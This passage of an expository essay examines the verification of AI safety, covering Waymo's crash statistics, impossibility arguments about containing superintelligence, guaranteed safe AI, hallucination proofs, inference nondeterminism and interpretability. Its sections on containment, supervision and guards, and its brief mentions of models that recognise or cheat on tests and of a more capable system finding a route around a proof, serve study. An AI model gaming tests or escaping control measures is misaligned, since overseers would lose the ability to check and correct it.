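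Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently at the same individual rates. On some inputs, eight programs failed at once. Some inputs were harder than others, and programmers working separately made mistakes on the same ones.

Using different versions still helped, with majority votes among three of the programs failing about 19 times less often, on average, than single programs. But nobody can calculate the benefit by multiplying the individual failure rates, and Butler and Finelli pointed out that measuring the true rate of joint failure takes as long as testing any other very reliable system.

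Littlewood and John Rushby proposed a way round this in 2012 that combines proof with testing. Suppose a complicated program A fails on 1 in 1,000 demands, a rate that testing can establish. Suppose B is a backup simple enough to verify, and an assessor puts the chance that it contains any fault at 1 in 1,000. If B has no faults, it cannot fail on the inputs that make A fail. The chance that both fail on a given demand is therefore at most one in a million. The estimate for B is the weak point because it is a judgement about how likely the proof, the specification or its assumptions are to be wrong.

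### How many miles a driverless car needs

Road deaths are also rare per mile driven, though much more common than the failures that aircraft designers worry about. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculates how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. The same rule as before, with miles in place of hours, gives 3 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), so a fleet must drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate is no higher.

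A fleet that has some fatal crashes needs far more. To estimate a rate to within 20%, a fleet must record about 96 deaths, because the random variation in a count is roughly its square root and 1.96/√96 is 0.2. At the human rate, 96 deaths take 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so they need far fewer miles:

| What the fleet has to show, with 95% confidence | Miles for deaths | Miles for reported injuries |
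|---|---|---|
| Its rate is no higher than the human rate, if it has no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| Its rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| Its rate is lower than the human rate, if it is 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million |

In the last row, the fleet has an 80% chance of success. Kalra and Paddock imagined 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, which would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. They concluded that developers could not establish the cars' safety by test driving before offering them to the public.

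Since then, one company has covered almost that distance on public roads. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. This exceeds every figure in the injury column and none in the column for deaths. Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same parts of the same five urban areas, regardless of who was at fault:

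| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Chance cannot explain these differences. At the human drivers' rate, Waymo's cars would have had about 58 crashes involving serious injury or death, but they had about three. If 58 were the true average, the probability of three or fewer would be about 2 in 10²¹.

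A more realistic worry is that the benchmark is wrong. Waymo has to report any contact that causes damage, whereas many human drivers never call the police. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, an analysis by the insurance industry institute IIHS, estimated that only 22% of 736 crashes involving self-driving vehicles were serious enough for a reasonable person to report to the police. Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported and raises the injury benchmark to account for them. Without this adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.56 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower.

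The figures come from the company, though other researchers can check them against its reports to federal regulators. Understanding AI examined 78 crashes involving a driverless Waymo between August 2025 and March 2026 in which someone was hurt or an airbag deployed. Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind in 48 of them. The reviewers found the fault mixed or unclear in only four crashes, not counting a few others in which a Waymo had stopped where it should not have.

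In one of those, a routing error took a Waymo onto a freeway it was not qualified to use, where it stopped in the right-hand lane. An SUV swerving around it hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Waymo's comparison leaves out crashes like this, in which nothing touched the Waymo, because police data on human drivers also omit vehicles that were not hit. The rule treats both sides alike, but if driverless cars cause this kind of harm more often than people do, the comparison would not show it.

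### What the mileage has not settled

The data are therefore strong evidence that Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the city streets where they operate. They do not yet show whether the cars also cause fewer deaths. At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused about three over Waymo's mileage. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would still have had a 5% chance of causing none. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it does not report them separately.

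Waymo's record also includes a fatal crash in San Francisco in January 2025 that involved one of its unoccupied cars, according to Humanoid Liability, a website that tracks such incidents. If that crash counts as one death, regardless of fault, the distance needed to show a rate no higher than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles rises from 275 million to about 435 million miles.

A large improvement is easier to demonstrate than the 20% in Kalra and Paddock's example. If Waymo's true death rate were 80% below the human one, 580 million miles of driving would give a better than 80% chance of showing that it was lower. Quartz (2026) gives Waymo's total through March 2026 as more than 220 million miles, so its cars drove about 50 million miles in the following three months. At that pace they would pass 580 million around the end of 2027. The exact mileage needed depends on the benchmark, because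 the national rate covers freeways and country roads and had risen to about 1.2 by 2024.

The injury results may not hold in other conditions. Quartz notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. The comparison also excludes freeways, and none of the five areas gets much snow. Some types of crash are too rare to judge. The cars were in 9 head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, against an expected 13, and the difference could be chance. The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the results do not show how the cars compare with a sober, attentive driver. Other companies' fleets need their own evidence, and Understanding AI reports that the other American fleets are much smaller and generally less open about their crashes.

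The total also pools many versions of Waymo's software. Each version has driven too few miles to be judged separately, so Waymo evaluates new releases by other methods, including simulation, before they carry passengers. Unlike one bad human driver, a mistake in a release can affect the whole fleet. Humanoid Liability describes a software recall in December 2025, after Waymo's cars repeatedly and illegally passed stopped school buses.

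## Whether the impossibility theorems apply to AI

Waymo's mileage is statistical evidence about past driving. A proof of safety would cover every situation in advance, but some researchers argue that nobody will ever have one for advanced AI, because the theorems of Turing and Rice rule it out. Their argument has three premises:

1. Safe behaviour is a semantic property, because it depends on what a program does.
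2. An advanced AI system can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can.
3. A safety verifier must give the right answer about every such system.

Some programs are safe and others are not, so by Rice's theorem no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it is safe.

This reasoning is valid, but it rules out only a single verifier that works for all programs. Several writers draw a broader conclusion. Dougherty (2026), in *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses*, says that guarantees of "aligned" AI behaviour "can never be total" because of Rice's theorem. *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) treats the halting problem as proof that digital computers cannot predict the outcome of their algorithms before running them. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* argues from Gödel's and Turing's theorems that any sufficiently expressive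 AI system will behave unpredictably. If these readings were right, they would also apply to ordinary software, which programmers write in languages that can express any computation. Yet the seL4 proof covers every request the kernel can receive, given its assumptions, and anyone can predict the output of a program that only prints the number 7.

Safety depends mostly on what a program does, as the argument assumes, though timing also matters, since a car that brakes two seconds late is dangerous. But a designer can check the program's text for something that guarantees safe behaviour. For example, a program that contains no instruction to send data, and cannot change its own text, will never send any. This check does not contradict Rice's theorem, because it also rejects some safe programs, namely those that contain such an instruction but never reach it.

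### A program that does harm only if another one stops

The best-known version of the argument comes from Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which a journal published in 2021. Their proof works like the password example for Rice's theorem, with harm in place of the password. For any Turing machine T and any input I, they consider this program:

```
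halt_harm(T, I):
    run T on I
    harm_humans()
```

Running T in isolation harms nobody, so this program does harm exactly when T stops on I. A perfect harm checker would therefore solve the halting problem.

To apply this to AI, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence, a system far more intelligent than any human, can simulate any Turing machine, and that its input can describe any program. This assumption addresses the objection that engineers have only one system to check, not all possible programs. If one fixed system can run any program its input describes, there are infinitely many questions about how it behaves on different inputs, and no algorithm answers all of them correctly.

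The result depends on a strict definition of containment, in which the controller must stop the machine whenever it would do harm and let it run otherwise. The proof does not rule out a controller that also stops some harmless runs, just as Astrée raises some false alarms. A controller that blocks everything is safe but useless, and the theorem does not establish how much usefulness a better one would have to give up.

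The proof also requires the controller to predict harm before the program starts. In the example, all the harm comes from one labelled operation, `harm_humans()`, so a guard that refuses to carry it out would prevent the harm without knowing whether T ever stops. In 2000 the computer scientist Fred Schneider worked out that the rules such a guard can enforce are those whose violation happens at a definite moment in the run, such as "never send a message after reading a secret file". Real harm is rarely labelled in this way. An email may be helpful or part of a fraud, depending on who receives it and what they do next. Recognising harm would be just as difficult if the halting problem were solvable.

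Alfonseca and colleagues reject the idea of restricting the system so that engineers can verify it. They argue that a superintelligence would be written in a general-purpose language and take the state of the world as its input, and that a system restricted enough to verify could not handle problems such as epidemics and poverty. This is a prediction about what useful systems will be like, and no theorem supports it. Programs in a general-purpose language can be verified, since seL4, a formally verified operating system kernel, is written mostly in C.

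### Finite machines and machines that rewrite themselves

A common objection to applying these theorems to AI is that real computers have finite memory, which makes the halting problem decidable for them. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) tries to answer this objection with a theorem by Boris Trakhtenbrot. Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can determine, for every statement of first-order logic (the standard logic of "all" and "some"), whether the statement is true of all finite structures.

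The proof again uses a Turing machine M. A run of M can be recorded in a table with a row for each moment and a column for each square of the tape. A logician can write a statement that is true of a table only if the table records a run of M from its start until M stops. If M stops, the statement is true of some finite table. If M runs forever, it is true of none, so its negation is true of every finite table. An algorithm that recognised the statements true of all finite structures would therefore solve the halting problem.

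Gumbau Mezquita infers that no general method can certify AI systems as safe on all possible finite hardware, but accepts that certification for any one fixed, finite system is decidable by exhaustive search. The second point matters more to engineers, because a company knows the largest machine it will use, and there are finitely many configurations up to that size. Even without a size limit, people can prove some things about a particular program, such as that it correctly sorts lists of every length.

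The second part of the paper covers systems that repeatedly modify themselves by a fixed rule, which turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. Whether a program keeps its current status, safe or unsafe, after the next change is then a semantic property, so by Rice's theorem no algorithm can decide it for every program. The proof assumes that programs with identical behaviour always behave identically after the change too, which may not hold for a system that edits its own text. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that an algorithm can certify a system as permanently safe only once the system's behaviour has stopped changing.

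This conclusion is too strong. Suppose a factory robot can rewrite its planning software at any time, but a separate circuit that it cannot alter blocks every command above a certain speed. The robot's behaviour may change every day, yet a proof about the circuit shows that the motors will never receive a faster command. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem may not apply if designers restrict the changes a system can make, and notes that the system then loses some capacity for self-improvement.

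The paper also argues that a second AI system cannot solve the problem by supervising the first. A weaker supervisor will miss some violations, while an equally capable one needs its own supervisor, and so on without end. But a supervisor can be much weaker than the system it checks if that system has to supply evidence. Lean's kernel, for example, could not have found most of the proofs it accepts, but it only has to check each step. This method would still block a safe action whose proof is too hard to find, so it too gives up some usefulness in exchange for certainty.

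### Choosing a system that is easy to check

Engineers can also choose a system they know how to verify, as the designers of eBPF did when they rejected all loops. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to AI in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They accept that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned, so they propose starting from a few components with proven properties and combining them only in ways that preserve those properties. This produces an infinite family of systems, each with a proof.

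Their simplest design is a filter. A model that always finishes produces an output, and a second program, the judge, approves or rejects it. If the judge rejects the output, the system instead gives a reply that the judge is known to approve. The system therefore never gives an output the judge would reject, whatever the model has learned. For instance, if an image classifier should report a probability but sometimes outputs 1.3, a filter can replace any number above 1 with 1.

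The guarantee depends on how accurately the judge classifies outputs. It is easy to write a program that recognises numbers between 0 and 1, but nobody knows how to write one that recognises exactly the harmless answers. AI companies filter the output of language models, but they train the filters on examples, so there is no proof that the filters catch every harmful answer.

Melo and colleagues also want every AI system to have a guaranteed stopping point. A language model writes until it produces a marker that ends the text, which might never happen, so operators set a maximum length. An agent, a program that calls a model repeatedly to carry out a task, adds another loop and needs its own limit. One proposal is to subtract from the system's reward a penalty that grows exponentially with time, so that continuing eventually loses more reward than it could gain. This works only if the system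 actually pursues that reward, whereas a counter that cuts the power works regardless.

Even if a program is guaranteed to stop, its other properties may be undecidable. Suppose a program takes a whole number n, runs some Turing machine M for n steps, and prints "swordfish" if M has stopped by then. The program finishes on every input, but it prints "swordfish" for some input only if M eventually stops, and no algorithm can decide that for every M. To make such properties decidable, the inputs must also have a maximum length, so that there are finitely many to check.

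Even then, the number of steps may be far too large. Melo and colleagues suggest 2⁸⁰ steps as a tractable limit, but a processor performing a billion steps a second would need 38 million years to complete that many. They also point out that a decidable system is not necessarily aligned, since the check may show that it is unsafe.

### The cost of checking a neural network

A neural network with a maximum input length and a fixed number of steps computes a finite function, so in principle someone could try every input. But a language model that reads 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible inputs, so a practical verifier must check vast numbers of them at once.

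Many networks consist of units called ReLUs, which pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with 0. If we know which each unit is doing, the network reduces to a linear formula that is easy to analyse. But 300 units allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Guy Katz and colleagues showed in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, and so probably intractable in the worst case.

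The reason is that a network can encode a logic puzzle. Suppose x, y and z are each 0 (false) or 1 (true), and the puzzle requires at least one of them to be true. The expression

1 − max(0, 1 − x − y − z)

equals 1 if the requirement is met and 0 if it is not, and a single ReLU can compute the "max" part. A network can calculate such an expression for every requirement in the puzzle and add up the results. With a few more units to keep the inputs close to 0 or 1, the total can reach the number of requirements only if the puzzle has a solution. A fast verifier for networks would therefore be a fast solver for all such puzzles.

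Katz and colleagues nevertheless verified useful properties of real networks. Their tool splits a unit into its two cases only when necessary. They applied it to a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The prototype used 45 networks of 300 ReLUs, each about ten times as large as the networks earlier methods could analyse. Later tools have verified some networks with millions of parameters, usually by showing that very small changes to a particular input leave the answer unchanged. The largest language models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more.

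Most language models are transformers, networks that combine information from all positions in a text. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, studied a basic question about them, whether any input at all leads to a given output. A company might ask, for example, whether its spam filter ever accepts a message that contains all the words on a list. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, studied the same question for a simplified type of transformer in which each position takes information from only one other position at a time. The difficulty depends on what the verifier may assume:

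| Assumption about inputs and numbers | Difficulty in the worst case | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs of any length, with numbers that gain digits as the input grows | Undecidable | Sälzer and colleagues |
| Inputs of at most n symbols | Decidable, but NP-complete when measured against n | Sälzer and colleagues |
| Inputs of any length, with a fixed number of digits | Decidable, but at least exponentially hard | Sälzer and colleagues |
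| The same, for the simplified transformers | Decidable, but EXPSPACE-complete | Bergsträßer and colleagues |

EXPSPACE-complete problems are the hardest problems that a computer can solve with an exponential amount of memory. Computer scientists have proved that these problems have no fast algorithm, but they only believe this about NP-complete problems.

The proof by Bergsträßer and colleagues uses small transformers that check whether their input correctly counts up to 2^(2^N). For N = 10 this is about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸, so the shortest input that such a transformer accepts has more symbols than the observable universe has atoms. A deployed model has a maximum input length, so the second row of the table describes it better. The problem in that row is still hard, but the extreme difficulty in the last row comes from inputs that will never occur.

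Few researchers have tried to verify transformers, according to *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026). Sälzer and colleagues add that the existing methods are incomplete, so they may fail to certify a model that does have the required property. Incomplete methods are compatible with the hardness results, but experiments are needed to find out how often they succeed on real models.

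### Tools and external memory

A language model with a limited input cannot carry out every computation, but an agent built around one may be able to. Suppose the agent keeps a long file and gives the model one symbol from it at a time, along with the current state. The model returns a new symbol, a new state and a direction. The agent writes the new symbol to the file, records the new state and moves one symbol in that direction. The agent then works as a Turing machine, with the file as its tape and the model as its table of rules.

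In 2023 Dale Schuurmans connected a Google language model with 540 billion parameters to an external memory. Without retraining the model, he wrote prompts that made it simulate a 15-state universal Turing machine, which can run any program. If the memory is unlimited, no algorithm can determine, for every starting content of the memory, whether such a system will ever stop.

Undecidability therefore returns when a model has unlimited memory and time, even though every call to the model finishes. Real storage is finite, and the question becomes decidable again if an operator limits the agent to 10,000 steps and a gigabyte of storage. But there are still far too many possible runs to search. For someone who must approve an arbitrary agent, it makes little practical difference whether a complete check is impossible or would take longer than the age of the universe. In both cases, the practical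 solution is to restrict the agent, for example by limiting which tools it can use and what each tool can do.

### Whether alignment is solvable

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) uses many of these hardness results to argue that nobody can solve alignment, even for a fixed and agreed target. Großmann defines a solution as a reliable guarantee that holds across open-ended conditions of use. Besides the limits on verification, the paper cites a 2026 proof that for some language models, no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. It also points out that developers train models on a finite number of examples, so a model may learn something that fits the examples but differs from what the developers intended.

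Großmann acknowledges that the computational results describe the worst case, and that people can achieve narrow, well-specified aims under restricted conditions. The results therefore do not show that the particular systems people want to build are impossible to verify. Großmann replies that a general guarantee must cover the worst case. That is true, but a developer may need a guarantee for only one system.

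The argument from rare failures does not depend on any impossibility theorem. If a model did something dangerous in one conversation in a million and had a billion conversations a day, it would do so a thousand times a day. This supports the weak claim that some risk remains after every safeguard. Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on how much damage each failure does and whether one failure can lead to others.

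### Provably safe AI

In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed a programme they called guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts:

1. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
2. A safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable.
3. A verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification in that model, or that it does so with at least some stated probability.

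Suppose an AI system controls the valves of a chemical plant. The world model describes how the valves affect the pressure in a tank, and the specification requires the pressure to stay below a limit. The system that designs the control program can be arbitrarily complex, and it can also search for a proof that the program meets the specification. The plant uses the program only if the verifier accepts the proof. Rice's theorem does not prevent this, because the verifier may reject safe programs that lack a proof.

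Critics doubt that the first two parts are possible for the risks that matter most. In 2024 Andrew Dickson argued that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world, and that nobody has models or measurements detailed enough to support strong guarantees against complex threats. Proving that a DNA synthesiser makes only sequences on an approved list needs little more than a model of the machine, but proving that none of its products could ever harm anyone would need a model of the human body and of everything people might do with those products.

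"Harm" is also hard to specify because it can depend on facts that nobody yet knows. Großmann gives the example of an AI system that helps a company design a drug by improving how two proteins bind. This seems harmless until someone discovers a new pathogen that uses almost the same kind of binding. The same work could then help an attacker, even though neither the system nor the request has changed.

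Supporters can reply that a world model may include uncertainty. An engineer who does not know how fast a valve closes can require the proof to hold for every speed in a plausible range. This helps with unknown quantities but not with mechanisms that the model leaves out. The programme therefore looks most promising for confined systems with a clear physical limit, such as a plant or a power grid. It is much less developed for an assistant that talks to millions of people, because nobody has a suitable model of how they will respond.

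### Errors that every language model must make

Language models sometimes state falsehoods fluently, which researchers call hallucination. In 2024 Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli published a proof that hallucination is inevitable for any computable language model. They represent the correct answers as a function from questions to answers, and define a hallucination as any answer that differs from the correct one.

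The proof resembles Turing's. The models in some computable series are listed as m₁, m₂, m₃ and so on, and all possible questions as q₁, q₂, q₃ and so on. The "correct" answer to qₙ is defined as one that none of the first n models gives. The first model is then wrong about every question, and the thousandth about every question from q₁₀₀₀ onwards, so every model in the list is wrong about infinitely many questions.

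The proof defines the correct answers in terms of the models' outputs, so it does not identify any error about geography or medicine. Some natural questions are also impossible for any model to always answer correctly, such as whether a given program stops. But neither result shows that errors are common. In 2025 Atsushi Suzuki and colleagues proved that enough good training data can make the probability of a hallucination negligible, even if a model must still be wrong about infinitely many inputs.

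The two results are compatible because users rarely ask very long questions. For any small probability, such as one in a billion, there is some length that questions exceed less often than that. Only finitely many questions are that length or shorter, so a table listing the correct answer to each would be computable, and it would be wrong less than once in a billion questions. Nobody could build such a table, but its existence shows that computability alone does not force a noticeable error rate.

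A model can also decline to answer. Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech argued in 2025 that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a system could answer the questions it has reliable answers to and reply "I don't know" to the rest. Like a sound program analysis, it would avoid false answers by sometimes giving none. Under Xu and colleagues' definition, "I don't know" would count as an error whenever a correct answer exists, so the disagreement between the two papers is partly over how to define hallucination.

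Kalai and colleagues also explained why models guess. Initial training teaches models to imitate text, which gives them little basis for predicting facts that follow no pattern, such as people's birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to admit ignorance, but most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never lowers the score.

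They propose subtracting points for wrong answers. If the test states a confidence threshold t, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, which is 3 points when t is 0.75. At that threshold, a model that is right with probability p earns p − 3(1 − p) points on average by answering, which is positive only if p is above 0.75. A model with a 60% chance of being right would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, so it does better to abstain.

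### A learning problem that ZFC cannot settle

In 2019 Shai Ben-David and colleagues showed that whether a task is learnable can be independent of ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics. In their task, an unknown process picks numbers between 0 and 1 from a finite set, which can be any size. The learner sees a sample of fixed size and must name a finite set that will contain most of the process's future picks.

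Whether any learner can succeed depends on how many real numbers there are. Suppose the continuum hypothesis is true. Mathematicians can then arrange the numbers between 0 and 1 in an order in which the numbers before any given one form a list that can be labelled 1, 2, 3 and so on. Take any three numbers from the sample:

1. Keep the one that comes last in the order, and call it x.
2. Find the other two on x's list. Keep the one with the higher label, and call it y.
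3. Form the set that contains x, y and everything with a lower label than y on x's list.

The numbers x and y alone determine this finite set, which contains all three numbers. By repeating such steps, a learner can use a few numbers from a large sample to define a finite set that covers most of the sample, and therefore probably most future picks. If instead infinitely many sizes of infinity lie between the whole numbers and the real numbers, no learner succeeds. If ZFC is consistent, it rules out neither case.

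The result has no direct effect on a computer, which stores each number with a fixed number of digits. A 64-bit format has at most 2⁶⁴ values, so the learner can name the finite set of all of them, which contains every future pick. The successful learner in the proof is also a mathematical function, not an algorithm. It relies on an ordering nobody can write down, and Klaas Pieter Hart showed in 2019 that no reasonably well-behaved function can do the compression step.

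For the common task of sorting examples into two classes, a quantity called the VC dimension determines whether learning is possible. Ben-David and colleagues concluded from their result that no similar quantity can characterise learnability for every task in their more general framework. The result does not show that any practical learning problem is undecidable in ZFC.

### Predicting a more intelligent agent

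Another argument starts from intelligence instead of computability. If a novice could predict every move of a chess champion, the novice could play them and be just as strong. A weaker player therefore cannot predict all of a stronger player's moves. The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge made a similar point about superhuman characters in fiction, and Roman Yampolskiy presented the argument in 2019 as an impossibility result about AI.

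The argument rules out only predicting every move. Many individual moves are easy to predict, such as the only legal reply to a check. The argument also holds only if the novice works unaided. Someone with an exact copy of a chess program, including its settings and any random numbers it uses, can learn its next move by running the copy first. This requires a powerful enough computer but no skill at chess. To predict a system that acts in the world this way, the person would also need to know what inputs it will receive.

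The outcome may be predictable even when the moves are not. The Elo rating system, which chess organisations use to rank players, gives a player rated d points above an opponent an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. For a gap of 800 points this is 0.99. A spectator who cannot follow the game can therefore be nearly certain who will win. The rules also support predictions about both players, since neither will move a bishop along a row, however brilliant it might be to do so.

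Both kinds of prediction have limits when the stronger player is an AI system acting in the world. To predict that the system will succeed, we need to know what it is trying to achieve. We know that a chess program is trying to win, but if a company is wrong about its system's goal, confidence in the system's ability is a reason for more concern. The constraints on an AI system are also less certain than the rules of chess. A designer may have proved that a program cannot open a network connection, but a more capable system may find a route that the proof's model leaves out.

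People can still check some results that they could not have predicted. Few people could find the factors of a 200-digit number, but anyone with a computer can multiply two proposed factors and see whether they are right. An overseer can therefore rely on a more intelligent system for tasks whose results are easy to check. Checking is hardest for tasks such as planning economic policy, where a mistake may not become visible for years.

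## Why current AI systems are hard to predict

Running an exact copy of a chess program reveals its next move, but the same method often fails with a commercial language model, because two runs on the same question can give different answers. Even a model that always repeats itself may do something unexpected when the question changes. These difficulties have several causes, and engineers can remove some of them completely:

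| Source of unpredictability | Can anyone remove it? |
|---|---|
| Random choice of words | Yes, by changing a setting |
| Rounding that depends on other users' requests | Yes, at some cost in speed |
| Behaviour that nobody can read from the model's weights | Only in part so far |
| Failures too rare to appear in tests | No, but researchers can sometimes estimate how common they are |
| Tests that the model recognises or cheats on | In part, with more realistic and better guarded tests |
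| New kinds of users and surroundings | No, but designers can limit what the system is able to do |

### Different answers to the same question

A language model calculates a probability for every token that could come next, and the software running it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20% at temperature 1, they have about 94% and 6% at temperature 0.5. Companies use random choice because it makes the text more varied, but anyone who controls the software can turn it off by setting the temperature to 0, which makes the software always pick the most probable token.

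Turning off random sampling should make a language model give identical answers to the same prompt, but it often doesn't, because computers round numbers and the order of an addition can therefore change its result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8 rounds to 101.

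The last digits of one user's results from a language model depend on how many other people are using the server at that moment. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines published in September 2025, traces this to how the server groups requests. It handles requests from several users together in a batch, and the software splits up long sums differently for small and large batches to keep the whole graphics chip busy. Many engineers had blamed the unpredictable order in which the chip's processors finish, but the chip returns exactly the same bits if it repeats the same multiplication on the same data.

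The company tested this by giving Qwen3-235B, an openly available Chinese model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the date of Feynman's birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

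The engineers then rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. They measured the slowdown with a smaller model on a single chip. Generating 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 seconds with the new calculations, or 42 seconds after they improved one part. They had put little effort into making the code fast.

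Other measurements of how much repeatable answers slow a system vary widely. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) found that a server handling 11 requests normally produced 931 tokens a second, but about 415 if one request needed a repeatable answer, because the slower calculations then applied to all of them. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured losses of up to 74%. *EigenAI* (2026), which describes a company's own system, reports an added delay of about 1.8%.

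Other methods take less computing time. Gond and colleagues generate text the fast way, recalculate it in blocks of a fixed size, and go back whenever a token differs. More than half of the requests needed no correction. Zhao and colleagues instead pad every batch to the same size with dummy entries, which produced between 15% and 324% more text per second than the fixed-order calculations. According to *Detent* (2026), two widely used programs for running language models, vLLM and SGLang, now include repeatable modes.

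These differences in rounding matter because each token affects all later ones. When Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests individually and then in batches, the two outputs for each request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but soon after the first difference they had almost nothing in common. Zhao and colleagues cite a study in which supposedly repeatable runs of one model on the same task produced scores up to 70% apart. They guarantee repeatable results only for a fixed combination of chip, software version and number format, so a company that replaces its hardware may get different answers.

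Repeatability makes a fault easier to investigate, because an engineer can reproduce the conversation in which it happened, but it does not help anyone predict the answer to a question nobody has asked yet. The logistic map is also repeatable, yet a tiny change in its starting value soon produces very different values.

### Why reading the weights is not enough

The calculations inside a language model are simple. A few hundred lines of code multiply, add and compare numbers, and everything the model has learned is in its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Anyone who downloads an open model has all its weights and can calculate its response to any prompt. But a company wants to know how the model will respond to millions of prompts that nobody has tried, and for that it would need a description of the model's behavior that is shorter than a list of all the responses.

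Nobody has a description of how a large AI model works that a person could read and understand. A model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes at the usual precision. Engineers can often store the weights less precisely, in about 4 gigabytes, without changing the model's behaviour much, but that is still far too much for a person to read. Individual weights are also hard to interpret. The programmers who wrote the seL4 kernel had a reason for each line, whereas training repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly in whatever direction improves the model's predictions. The computer scientist Edward Lee points out that a complete account of why such a system refused somebody a loan might be a trillion arithmetic operations that led to a number below one.

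Partial explanations can still be useful. In 2016 Marco Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained an image classifier on pictures in which the wolves stood in snow and the dogs did not. A method that highlights the most influential parts of a picture then showed that the classifier was relying on the snow. Anyone who saw the highlighted pictures could predict that the classifier would mistake a husky in snow for a wolf.

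Explaining a language model is harder, partly because a single unit in the network can respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network to separate the model's activity into "features" that ideally have one meaning each. In 2024 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI extracted 16 million features from GPT-4. To measure what the features missed, they replaced part of GPT-4's internal activity with a version rebuilt from them. The altered model predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power, so the features left out much of what GPT-4 used.

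In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used similar features to trace how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku reaches particular answers. When it adds 36 and 59, one group of features estimates the approximate sum and another computes the last digit, 5, which together give 95. But when asked how it did this, the model describes carrying the one, as taught in school. The researchers reported that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those explanations covered only part of the calculation.

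Researchers can also train models that are easier to interpret. Later in 2025, researchers at OpenAI trained small models in which nearly all the weights were zero. For simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string, they could isolate a mechanism with a few parts and check that it was enough to do the task. But such models need far more computing than ordinary models of the same ability. With current interpretability methods, researchers can explain some of a model's answers and find some of its faults, but they cannot yet list everything a large model might do.

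### Averages and particular abilities

Developers can forecast one property of a model remarkably well before training it. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text, on average. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this formula to the results of more than 400 training runs:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. A model with 70 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion tokens should have a loss of about 1.94, so the probability it gives to the token that actually comes next has a geometric average of e^(−1.94), or about 14%. If both numbers were ten times larger, the loss would fall to about 1.81 and the probability would rise to about 16%. OpenAI used the same approach to predict GPT-4's loss accurately from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth as much computing.

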